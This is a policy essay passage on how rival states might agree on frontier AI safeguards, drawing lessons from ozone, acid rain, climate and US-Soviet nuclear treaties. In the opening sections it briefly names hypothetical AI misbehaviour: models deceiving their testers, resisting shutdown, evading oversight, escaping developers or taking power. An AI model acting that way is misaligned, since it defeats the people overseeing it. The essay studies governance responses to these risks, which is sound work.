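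Arden and Belmar could use two warning signs, one for each fear. If either sign triggered a pause, Belmar would have to accept a warning it distrusted. If a pause required both, Arden's preferred sign would not be enough to trigger one. A milder response to the early sign would be easier to accept. For instance, they might hold a joint inspection if a model deceived its testers, but would stop training only after a more serious event.

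### Who decides when to act

Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry would let each participant decide what would make it act. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, selected by an independent panel with rotating members. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating their triggers for action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts, such as a company planning to move an escaped model's workload to a cloud provider that planned to shut down.

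Participants would have reasons to take their filings seriously. Mengesha suggests that good plans could earn easier regulatory treatment, public contracts or access to publicly owned computing power. Companies might also post a bond, a sum they would lose if the sign they had declared appeared and they failed to act. The plans' details could stay restricted to the authority and the participants concerned.

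The registry does not require Arden and Belmar to agree on a sign, so it suits states with very different threat models. But a sceptic can file a plan to do almost nothing, and no authority stands above the United States and China to grade their plans or keep their bonds. Publishing plans could also encourage a race to the bottom. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's proposed rules would let a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a capability threshold without them. That is also a conditional commitment, but one that leads to less caution.

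Wagman proposes that governments agree on the warning signs themselves. She doubts that the United States and China will soon share views on surveillance, censorship or military AI, but she thinks both would lose from AI that replicates itself, evades oversight or enables catastrophic attacks. Her pact requires much less agreement than a common view of how society should use AI. It still requires a partly shared threat model, because a government will treat growth in automated AI research as a warning only if it thinks such research could get out of control.

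Scholefield and colleagues would leave much of the judgment about risk to experts. Under their conditional treaty, developers of models above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine models at intervals during development. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, whether from misuse, loss of control or another malfunction, governments would have to make sure that its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only with both the United States and China.

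Under this treaty, either misuse or loss of control could justify a pause, so diplomats would not have to rank the two dangers. The institutes would instead have to settle what counts as "unacceptable". The American institute focuses on weapons and cybersecurity, so it might be slow to halt a model that had only resisted shutdown. China had no single official institute when the proposal appeared, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. The two countries would also have to accept each other's results, because each might let only its own testers examine its most sensitive models.

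Uncertain results would be especially divisive. Righetti assumes that governments will want proof of danger before they stop a company. Other researchers, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, want developers to prove that their models are safe, as companies must in many dangerous industries. Today's tests usually cannot prove either danger or safety, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Whichever side has to provide the proof will therefore tend to lose. A sceptical state could accept a treaty that lets companies continue unless someone proves danger, but it would probably reject one that stops them unless they prove safety.

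*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the burden of proof on developers from the start. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence now and resume it only when there is strong evidence of safety, which might include a record of solving misalignment problems over several years. The halt could last for decades.

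The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a new run of that size would be prohibited. Owners could keep no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because these would let developers build ever more capable models below the limits.

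Scher and colleagues oppose waiting for a warning sign, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. In the earlier example, if the sign gave timely warning in only one case out of four, Arden's expected gain from a conditional pause would drop from $21 billion to about $5 billion, slightly less than the $6 billion an immediate pause would be worth. They add that once a dangerous model had been trained, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how companies train it, and that while governments waited, chips would spread and become harder to track.

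The main concern behind the proposed halt is that superintelligent AI would pursue its own goals and take power from humans. Its proponents nevertheless expect that people unconcerned about this might support a halt because it would also reduce the risks of war, mass unemployment and misuse. That would be an incompletely theorized agreement, but the case for one is weaker here than for testing or incident notification. A halt would address the fears of someone worried only about bioterrorism, but restricting access to dangerous models would be a better remedy because it is far less burdensome than halting all frontier training.

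People who fear a rival's dominance or concentration of power would be split over the halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up America's lead and that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Supporters would also disagree about when to end the halt. A technical breakthrough might satisfy someone worried about misalignment but would not satisfy someone worried about unemployment. The proposal allows leaders to add conditions about jobs or power, each of which would make it harder to resume development. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a halt does not yet exist and suggest building up to one in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

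### When a hard case arises

The main objection to agreeing without shared reasons is that the parties will need those reasons later. Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where the parties' interests diverge.

Suppose Arden and Belmar promise to test every frontier model before release. Arden wants the tests because it fears that terrorists will use the models, while Belmar fears that a model will escape from its developer. An Arden company then builds a very capable model that it never intends to release, and sets thousands of copies to work on AI research inside its data centre. Arden considers the promise irrelevant because no terrorist can reach the model, but Belmar thinks this is the most dangerous thing the company could do. Arden has kept to the text, which only requires tests before release, and Belmar may conclude that the agreement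 was always worthless.

Sunstein's judges handle hard cases by comparing them with earlier ones, without settling their deeper disputes. They also have to reach a decision, and the losing side normally has to obey it, but Belmar can leave the agreement. It is less likely to leave if the agreement has a standing committee to settle narrow questions and is easy to amend. The two states can also look for hard cases in advance. If their officials had rehearsed a scenario about a model that stays inside the company, they would have found the gap before anyone had a reason to exploit it.

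States that share the same reasons can have such disputes too. Two states that both fear loss of control could still disagree about whether a sealed data centre is safe enough. Requiring a common threat model first would have delayed the agreement and might not have saved it.

An agreement is more vulnerable to change when states join for different reasons. Belmar may lose interest if researchers solve the problem of control, and Arden may lose interest if doctors find a cheap defence against engineered pathogens. Suppose each reason has a 10% chance of disappearing in any year, independently of the others. If both states rely on one shared reason, the agreement has a 59% chance of lasting five years. If each relies on a different reason, the agreement lasts only if both reasons do, and the chance falls to 35%. But if each state has two reasons of its own, either of which is enough to keep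 it in, the chance rises to 69%.

States that worry about different AI risks can still support an agreement to report incidents, because reporting helps with several dangers. A long halt in training depends much more on governments believing in one particular danger. Because a halt is expensive, a government that stops believing in that danger has a reason to leave the agreement.

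## Treaties on ozone, acid rain and climate signed under scientific doubt

Governments signed treaties on ozone depletion, acid rain and climate change while they still disagreed about how much harm the pollution did. Each time they began with a framework convention, which sets aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later agreements called protocols. Binding cuts followed on ozone and acid rain, and the countries that accepted them largely carried them out, but the limits on climate came late and were weak.

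### Ozone from Vienna to Montreal

A thin layer of ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet sunlight that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were destroying this layer. CFCs drift upwards unchanged until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, the American government scientist Albritton explains that a single chlorine atom can then destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules.

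The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat to the ozone layer might be smaller than scientists had thought, and some members of Congress used it to argue against regulation, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*.

Meadows recounts that when governments met in Vienna in March 1985, France, West Germany and Britain, which all had large CFC industries, were not convinced there was a problem. Governments also disagreed about the remedy, and each side proposed a rule that would mainly cost the other side money. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to ban CFC spray cans, as they had already done. The European Community preferred a ceiling on production capacity like the one it already had, which left its factories plenty of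 room to grow.

Governments settled for a convention that required no cuts. Its text (Centre for International Law, *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 1985) commits them to joint research, monitoring and data exchange. It requires them to control an activity only "should it be found" that the activity is harming the ozone layer or is likely to do so. The convention does not single out CFCs, which an annex lists among many substances that might affect ozone, including carbon dioxide and water vapour.

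In a separate resolution, the conference asked the UN Environment Programme to keep working on a CFC protocol and to hold a conference on it in 1987 if possible. UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985) records that Japan thought governments should wait for a scientific committee's results before deciding whether to continue. The resolution let negotiators work on the protocol without waiting for the convention to take effect, which happened only in September 1988, a year after they had finished the protocol.

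Two months after the Vienna meeting, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Some scientists blamed CFCs, while others suspected changes in the winds or the Sun's activity.

The ozone hole alarmed the public and probably hurried the politicians, but the scientists advising the negotiators did not cite it as a reason for a treaty because they had not agreed on its cause. According to Albritton, they also disagreed about ozone measurements elsewhere. Satellites showed large losses, but their instruments were known to drift, and six or seven years of data might be too few to establish a trend.

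The negotiators did have an international assessment of the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, to which about 200 scientists had contributed. The scientists' models predicted that the world would lose about 10% of its ozone within 75 years if CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year. Freezing emissions would limit the average loss to 1 or 2%, but the loss would still reach about 7% at the latitude of Oslo. Chlorine compounds stay in the atmosphere for about a century, so a modest early cut can do more than a drastic later one. Halving emissions at once prevents as much pollution over 40 years as waiting 20 years and then stopping completely.

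In spring 1987, experts from more than 30 countries agreed in principle on a freeze and a 20% cut, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1987). The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed that September, went further. Its original text, in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), has these main terms:

- Industrial countries would freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993, and cut it to 50% from July 1998.
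- They would freeze consumption of three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992.
- Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay all this by ten years.
- Members would stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty within a year of its taking effect.
- Expert panels would review the evidence before the members reconsidered the limits in 1990, and at least every four years after that.

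When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they had not agreed to stop using CFCs altogether, although the preamble mentions elimination as an ultimate objective. A large enough majority could have cancelled the last cut. Governments had also not decided what to do about members that broke the rules, and they had promised developing countries help without setting up a fund to pay for it.

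People who want to act before the science is settled often cite the Montreal Protocol, but Benedick, the chief American negotiator, supports both sides. He calls the science at the time "speculative" and notes that measurements had not shown the predicted losses outside the polar regions. He also considers an accepted body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution" among governments whose opening positions were incompatible. The negotiators largely shared a threat model, in which chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, but disagreed about whether the damage had begun and how bad it would become. The earlier Vienna Convention, which required no cuts, had needed much less agreement.

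### How governments tightened the ozone limits

The evidence arrived within months. Scientists who flew through the Antarctic ozone hole in August and September 1987 found that chlorine chemicals were its main cause. In March 1988 an international panel of more than 100 scientists, chaired by Watson, reported that ozone over much of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986, and that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the hole. The panel also found that earlier satellite reports of much larger global losses were wrong, so people had been right to distrust those instruments in 1987.

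DuPont, the largest CFC producer, refused a request from three American senators to stop making the chemicals, but about three weeks later it announced that it would stop. By September the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency was calling for cuts beyond those agreed at Montreal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000, and two years later in Copenhagen they moved the date to 1996. They also created a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did.

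Members could move quickly because the Montreal Protocol lets them tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, if that majority accounts for at least half of the members' consumption. The new limits bind every member after six months without further ratification. Adding a new chemical takes longer because each government has to ratify the change.

*The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes the success to this later tightening and the accompanying inventions. In 1979, studies by the Rand Corporation and the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% and 50%, whatever the price. Within about 15 years of the protocol, the world had cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%. According to the article, much of the help in making these cuts came from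 a panel of engineers, mostly from companies that used CFCs. They had been reluctant to help regulators before 1987, but once their companies faced a 50% cut, they needed to find alternatives. Engineers from rival companies checked one another's claims, and the panel repeatedly found that faster cuts were possible.

Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, according to the 2022 assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

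### Acid rain

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur gases that can travel hundreds of kilometres and fall as acid rain. In the late 1960s the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that pollution from Britain and continental Europe was killing fish in Scandinavian lakes. Sweden and Norway wanted binding cuts. Britain and West Germany, two of the largest polluters, doubted that their emissions were causing the damage and did not want to pay for cleaner power stations.

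In 1979 more than 30 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. They promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually "as far as possible", but set no figures or dates. They also included a footnote stating that the convention contained no rule on liability for damage. The Soviet Union's own reason for signing was that it wanted a joint project with the West during a thaw in the Cold War.

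The convention's most useful feature was its support for a shared monitoring network, EMEP, which had begun work in 1977. Stations across Europe measured sulphur in air and rain using common methods. Scientists combined these measurements with weather records and each country's emissions to estimate how much of the sulphur falling on one country came from another. Britain could still dispute the harm to Norwegian fish, but it became much harder to deny that British sulphur was reaching Norway. In 1984 governments agreed to share the network's costs.

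West Germany changed sides in 1982, after its scientists reported widespread damage to German forests. Some of them feared that whole forests would die. That did not happen, but the partly mistaken alarm helped produce the first emissions cuts. Britain held out because it had less to gain, since winds carried much of its pollution out to sea and towards its neighbours.

The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required members to cut sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The 30% was a round figure that a group of willing governments had already adopted, and scientists had not calculated that it would protect the lakes. Countries did not agree on targets based on how much acid different soils and waters could absorb until 1994, when Britain accepted an 80% cut by 2010.

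All members of the Helsinki Protocol met the 30% target, and together they cut emissions by more than half, but it is doubtful how much of this the treaty caused. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2005), Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova compared members with non-members. The countries that joined were already more inclined to cut emissions, so they found no effect from the protocol itself. The monitoring and talks may have helped create that inclination, but this kind of comparison cannot easily detect that.

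### Climate

By 1992 climate scientists agreed that greenhouse gases from human activity would warm the planet, but not on how fast or with what effects. They did not expect to detect the human influence clearly for another decade or so. That June, governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro. It aims to keep greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but does not define "dangerous". Industrial countries had to report their emissions and adopt policies aimed at returning them to 1990 levels by 2000, but the United States would not accept a binding target.

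The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrial countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. It set no limits for developing countries, including China. Months before the protocol was adopted, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement of this kind, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, which the United States has left twice, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

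Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about two-thirds higher in 2025 than in 1992. The climate talks have done some good, since the UN Environment Programme's forecast of warming by 2100 under existing policies fell from 3–3.5°C at the time of the Paris Agreement to 2.8°C in 2025. But that is well above the 2°C limit that governments have agreed.

The climate convention leaves "dangerous" undefined, but the ozone convention is nearly as vague, since it defines harm as "significant deleterious effects". Vague wording therefore probably does not explain why emissions kept rising after the climate convention was signed in 1992. Nor does a lack of scientific agreement, since emissions rose even as scientists became far more certain about the cause of warming.

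### What separated the three cases

| Condition | Ozone | Acid rain | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Other chemicals and processes, many available within a few years | Low-sulphur fuel, natural gas and equipment that removes sulphur from smoke | Few cheap ones in 1992; solar and wind power became cheap in the 2010s |
| Who had to change | A small number of chemical producers and the industries they supplied | Mainly power stations and heavy industry | Nearly every part of the economy |
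| Joint measurement | International assessments and a global network | EMEP | International assessments and national emissions reports |
| Trade measures | Bans on trade with non-members | None | None in the main treaties |
| Cost of the first limits | Small compared with the benefits | Moderate | High |

Joint measurement helped in all three cases, so it cannot explain why climate limits were weaker. Countries were able to cut the emissions that cause acid rain without trade measures. The cases differ most clearly in cost, the availability of substitutes and the number of people who had to change their behavior, but three cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

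In the late 1980s, the EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion to carry out and bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the cost. States can act under doubt much more easily when the same decision makes sense across such a wide range of estimates.

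### The same conditions for frontier AI

People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which chemical cooled it. Most AI customers similarly do not care whether a model has dangerous biological knowledge, so a developer could remove most of that knowledge from a general model, or reserve it for approved laboratories, and lose few customers. Loss of control is harder to address because customers want models that can work for long periods without supervision, and that ability is also a source of the danger. Nobody yet has an equally capable substitute that can be reliably controlled. The 1979 studies are a reason to be sceptical when companies insist that safeguards are impossible, and the engineers' panel suggests that companies look harder for solutions once a binding limit is coming.

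Frontier AI resembles CFCs in having few producers. DuPont alone had about a quarter of the CFC market, and a handful of companies in the United States and China train the most capable models. But making CFCs required a chemical factory, whereas anyone can copy a model whose weights its developer has published. The computing needed to match a given model also keeps falling, so the number of producers that matter may grow. The main CFC producers were also in countries that were mostly allies and did not expect refrigerants to decide who would dominate the world.

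Measurement is much harder for AI than for ozone-depleting gases. In 2018 scientists noticed that the atmosphere contained more of one banned CFC than official reports could explain. They traced much of it to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. A secret training run leaves traces such as electricity use and chip purchases, but foreign monitoring stations can't detect a model's dangerous behaviour inside a data centre. Governments would have to let outsiders in or trust one another's tests. A more modest programme like EMEP, which monitors air pollution across Europe, could still collect comparable incident reports, but it would need lasting support. Even for ozone, the World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring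 network shrinks*, 2026).

Trade measures might push countries to join an AI treaty, because frontier training depends on advanced chips that very few companies can make. Members could refuse to sell chips or computing power to countries outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol included a trade ban too, but a country could escape it by joining or by meeting the same limits. American chip controls apply to China whatever it does about safety, so they give Beijing no reason to accept a safety agreement. If Washington offered to relax them in return for verified limits, they would work more like the ozone rules, but Washington would have to give up some of the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

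The cost of coordination depends on the measure. Reporting incidents and testing for biological misuse are cheap compared with the harm they might prevent, as replacing CFCs was. A long halt to frontier training would be closer to the climate case, since it would affect much of the economy and governments disagree enormously about its benefits. Replacing CFCs would have been justified even if the EPA's figures had been wrong by a factor of a hundred. Estimates of AI risk can differ by that much, but a halt would be so expensive that the difference would determine whether it was justified.

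### A framework convention for AI

A framework convention lets governments join without accepting a limit. They agree on an objective, start sharing information, set up regular meetings and a small permanent staff, and adopt rules for adding protocols. Each protocol binds only the countries that ratify it. A country that doubts the danger can take part in the research but refuse the limits, and may change its mind later, as West Germany did.

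The main weakness is delay.

| Subject | Convention signed | First protocol with limits | When the limits applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | March 1985 | September 1987 | Freeze from July 1989 |
| Acid rain | November 1979 | July 1985 | 30% cut due by 1993 |
| Climate | June 1992 | December 1997 | 2008 to 2012 |

Even the fastest of the three treaties took more than four years to produce a working limit, which is a long time given how fast AI is advancing. Reluctant governments can also sign a convention instead of agreeing to a limit, then keep meeting for decades while the problem grows.

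*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a convention and an early safety protocol together to shorten the delay. The convention would aim to share AI's benefits, reduce global risks and make legitimate decisions about the technology's future. Governments could negotiate separate protocols on subjects such as military AI or concentration of power, so a dispute over one would not hold up the others.

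The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems with negligible global risk would need no international rules, and those with manageable risk would need licences based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop third-tier systems, with tolerable but serious risk. Nobody could develop systems in the fourth tier until better safeguards existed. A scientific commission would assess the risks, a political council would set the thresholds, and an agency would monitor compliance. A core group of countries could start the protocol, but it would eventually have to cover every country.

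Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that governments may have to act before they fully understand the risks. They also write that overcoming the political obstacles will require "a strong shared understanding of the risks" and of how to manage them. These statements are consistent if the first applies to a convention on research and reporting, which needs little agreement, and the second to the four tiers, which need a great deal. When scientists disagree, regulators under the proposal would use the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range. But a government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely would dispute which estimates are reasonable.

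The ozone treaties suggest a less ambitious design. Governments could start with incident reports and joint assessments, and begin work on a narrow protocol the same day, before the convention takes effect. The first limit could be mild, as long as members could vote to tighten it when the evidence changed. The United States and China would probably refuse to let other countries outvote them on frontier AI, so tightening a limit might have to require both their votes. That would keep the two most important members in the treaty, but it would also let either of them block every tighter limit.

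## Nuclear and biological agreements between rivals who saw the threat differently

Most of the countries that made CFCs were allies, so the ozone treaties are an imperfect guide to what the United States and China might agree on. Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer comparison. Each country feared a nuclear attack by the other, but they often disagreed about what made an attack likely.

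### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could help a country build a bomb, and its inspectors would look for secret work. Countries that broke the rules would face automatic punishment that no government could veto. The United States would destroy its own bombs only after the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one.

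Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb first and work out controls afterwards. Baruch's plan would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, whereas the Americans would have had to give up their bombs under Gromyko's without knowing whether the Soviets were building some.

In November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, persuaded Stalin to add international inspection to the Soviet proposals, because the Americans kept pointing out that it was missing. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, doubts that either man expected or even wanted an agreement. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet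 Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. By early 1947 the plan had no real chance of being adopted, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*.

The American and Soviet governments both knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. They disagreed about who was likely to use one, and each wanted the other to take the first risk. More scientific discussion would not have settled these disagreements. A more modest plan might have failed too, since Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

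### Scientists who disagreed by nationality

For the next decade the United States insisted that controls come before a ban, while the Soviet Union insisted on the reverse. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how both sides looked for a small first step to break the impasse. In 1957 both suggested a ban on nuclear tests.

People disagreed about how much harm nuclear tests did. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test killed a man on a Japanese fishing boat. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more deaths from cancer if such tests continued, while the physicist Edward Teller thought cigarettes shortened lives far more than the tests did (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). Governments also disagreed about the purpose of a test ban. The Soviet Union proposed one for its own sake, while the Western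 powers wanted it only as a step towards wider disarmament.

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to detect cheating before diplomats negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. In July and August 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva. They found that tests in the air or the sea would be fairly easy to detect, but that underground tests could be mistaken for earthquakes because both shake the earth in much the same way. They had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, a small American test called Rainier.

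The experts still agreed that a workable monitoring system was possible. It would have 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships. The British physicist William Penney estimated that it could identify 90% of seismic events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Five kilotons is about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The experts left open whether a country could veto an inspection on its own territory.

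That October the United States carried out more underground tests, and American scientists concluded that small explosions were harder to recognise than the Geneva experts had thought. James Fisk, who had led the American experts, told officials that further tests could raise or lower the estimates, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Soviet scientists did not want to reopen the 1958 report.

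When the two sides met again in late 1959, they fitted different formulas to the new data. M is the magnitude of the shaking and Y is the explosion's yield in kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas give the same magnitude for a test of about 45 kilotons but diverge for smaller ones. At 1 kiloton, the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets expected 4.2. Weaker earthquakes are much more common, so the Americans thought a monitoring system would have to distinguish a 1-kiloton test from 25,000 similar earthquakes a year. The Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000.

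The Soviets had excluded the smaller explosions from their calculation and discarded readings from some stations. The Americans accused them of distorting the numbers. Barth found the same national split over which seismograph to trust and over a theory that setting off a bomb in a large cavity could weaken its seismic signal 300-fold. But politics does not explain every position. The American physicist Hans Bethe supported a test ban, yet he defended the cavity theory, which implied that a ban would be harder to monitor.

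This is a difficult case for the view that experts bring governments together, because these scientists shared disciplines and data but gave their governments opposite advice. American and Chinese laboratories that run the same test on an AI model could similarly disagree about which results to count. Choosing the method of analysis before seeing the results would help, although in 1959 the two sides also argued about what they had agreed the year before.

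### The hotline and the test ban, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to encode, send and translate. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which did not require them to agree on who had caused the crisis. The line opened in August and used teleprinters, because typed messages left less room for misunderstanding than speech.

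After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the area. Without an explanation, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war. An AI incident channel could prevent the same kind of mistake.

Talks on a complete test ban remained stalled over inspections. In April 1963 the United States and Britain asked for seven automatic seismic stations and seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept only three stations and two or three inspections. Because neither side would compromise enough, they left underground tests out of the treaty, according to an official history from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed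 no inspectors because each side could monitor these tests from outside the other's territory.

Some of the treaty's supporters had reasons other than fallout. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes it as part of an unspoken settlement over Germany. Moscow feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons, which would be much harder to develop without atmospheric testing. US defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty could even increase America's nuclear lead, because the United States was better at testing underground.

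The two superpowers largely kept to the treaty, but some underground tests leaked radioactive material. In December 1970 an American test called Baneberry sent a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet into the air. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) shows that American officials thought Soviet leaks were "technical violations", but that each government avoided criticising the other in public. This restraint may have helped to preserve the treaty, but it also kept the public from learning how well the treaty was working.

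Excluding underground tests was a major concession. Countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades, about one a week, and the superpowers kept developing new weapons. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network proposed in 1958 would have done about ten times better than that, but governments never built it.

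They could have built at least some of the stations while arguing about whether the network would be good enough. The results might have settled the technical dispute within a few years, though supporters of testing would still have had military reasons to continue it. This is an argument for developing ways to verify limits on AI before anyone agrees to them.

### How missile defences became a danger

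In the 1960s, many American experts came to believe that defences against nuclear missiles could make war more likely. Suppose two states, Arden and Belmar, have 1,000 missiles each, and Arden builds a defence that can stop 100. If Belmar attacks first with all its missiles, 900 get through. But if Arden attacks first and destroys 900 of Belmar's missiles on the ground, its defence can stop the other 100. The defence does little to protect Arden from a surprise attack but could let it launch one safely. Belmar therefore has a reason to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to fire them before it loses them.

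Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, rejected this argument when British ministers put a version of it to him in London in February 1967. According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and was appalled that anyone would prefer offensive weapons because they were cheaper. If every country perfected its defences, he said, nuclear war would become impossible. In public he said defences prevented killing and did not cause arms races, according to a press report in the CIA's files.

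McNamara tried again that June, when Johnson met Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin would consider limits on defences only together with limits on offensive weapons, and he saw little hope of progress during the Vietnam War, according to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. Johnson and McNamara replied that they also wanted to limit both.

According to the London record, Kosygin told the British four months before Glassboro that he fully understood how one side's defences could lead the other to build more offensive weapons. He suspected that money saved on defences would pay for more missiles. So he knew the argument and rejected it, at least in part because he distrusted the people making it. His remarks cast doubt on the account in the Foreign Service Journal (2020), which describes the Soviet leaders at Glassboro as "baffled" and suggests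 that they had never heard the argument in detail, because the Soviet military kept nuclear strategy to itself.

Yet in May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and they later reduced this to one site. Satellites could photograph the large radars and launchers, so neither side had to admit inspectors.

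### Did the Soviets change their minds?

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler explains US-Soviet cooperation on nuclear arms through the spread of ideas. Because no nuclear war had taken place, leaders could not learn from experience how one might start and had to rely on theories and models. Adler argues that a community of American strategists and scientists supplied these, and that some of its members brought them into government under President Kennedy. Members of the community also explained their ideas to Soviet scientists, for example at the Pugwash conferences, which were unofficial meetings on nuclear dangers. By the time formal talks began in 1969, people on both sides could discuss defences in the same terms.

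Two later historians put much less weight on persuasion. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that even American officials disagreed about why they wanted the treaty. The State Department and the arms control agency believed that missile defences were destabilising. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought America could beat the Soviet Union at building them and wanted twelve sites.

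Laird and Packard changed their position when Congress became reluctant to pay for the system. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly over its first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. If the United States would have only two sites, Laird and Packard wanted a treaty that limited the Soviets to two as well. When more money later looked possible, they pressed for an agreement that gave the United States four sites for every Soviet one. Their side also secured the right to continue research and a clause that let either country withdraw.

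Cameron points out that both countries kept making their missiles more accurate and fitting each with several warheads, which also made a first strike more tempting. If stability had been their main aim, they would have tried harder to limit these weapons. Cameron attributes the agreements to pressures such as America's weariness after Vietnam, Nixon's need for a diplomatic success and the superpowers' shared wish to preserve their dominance. American defences were Moscow's greatest concern in the talks, so a Soviet leader who had never accepted the theory of stability could have signed simply to stop the Americans from building a better system.

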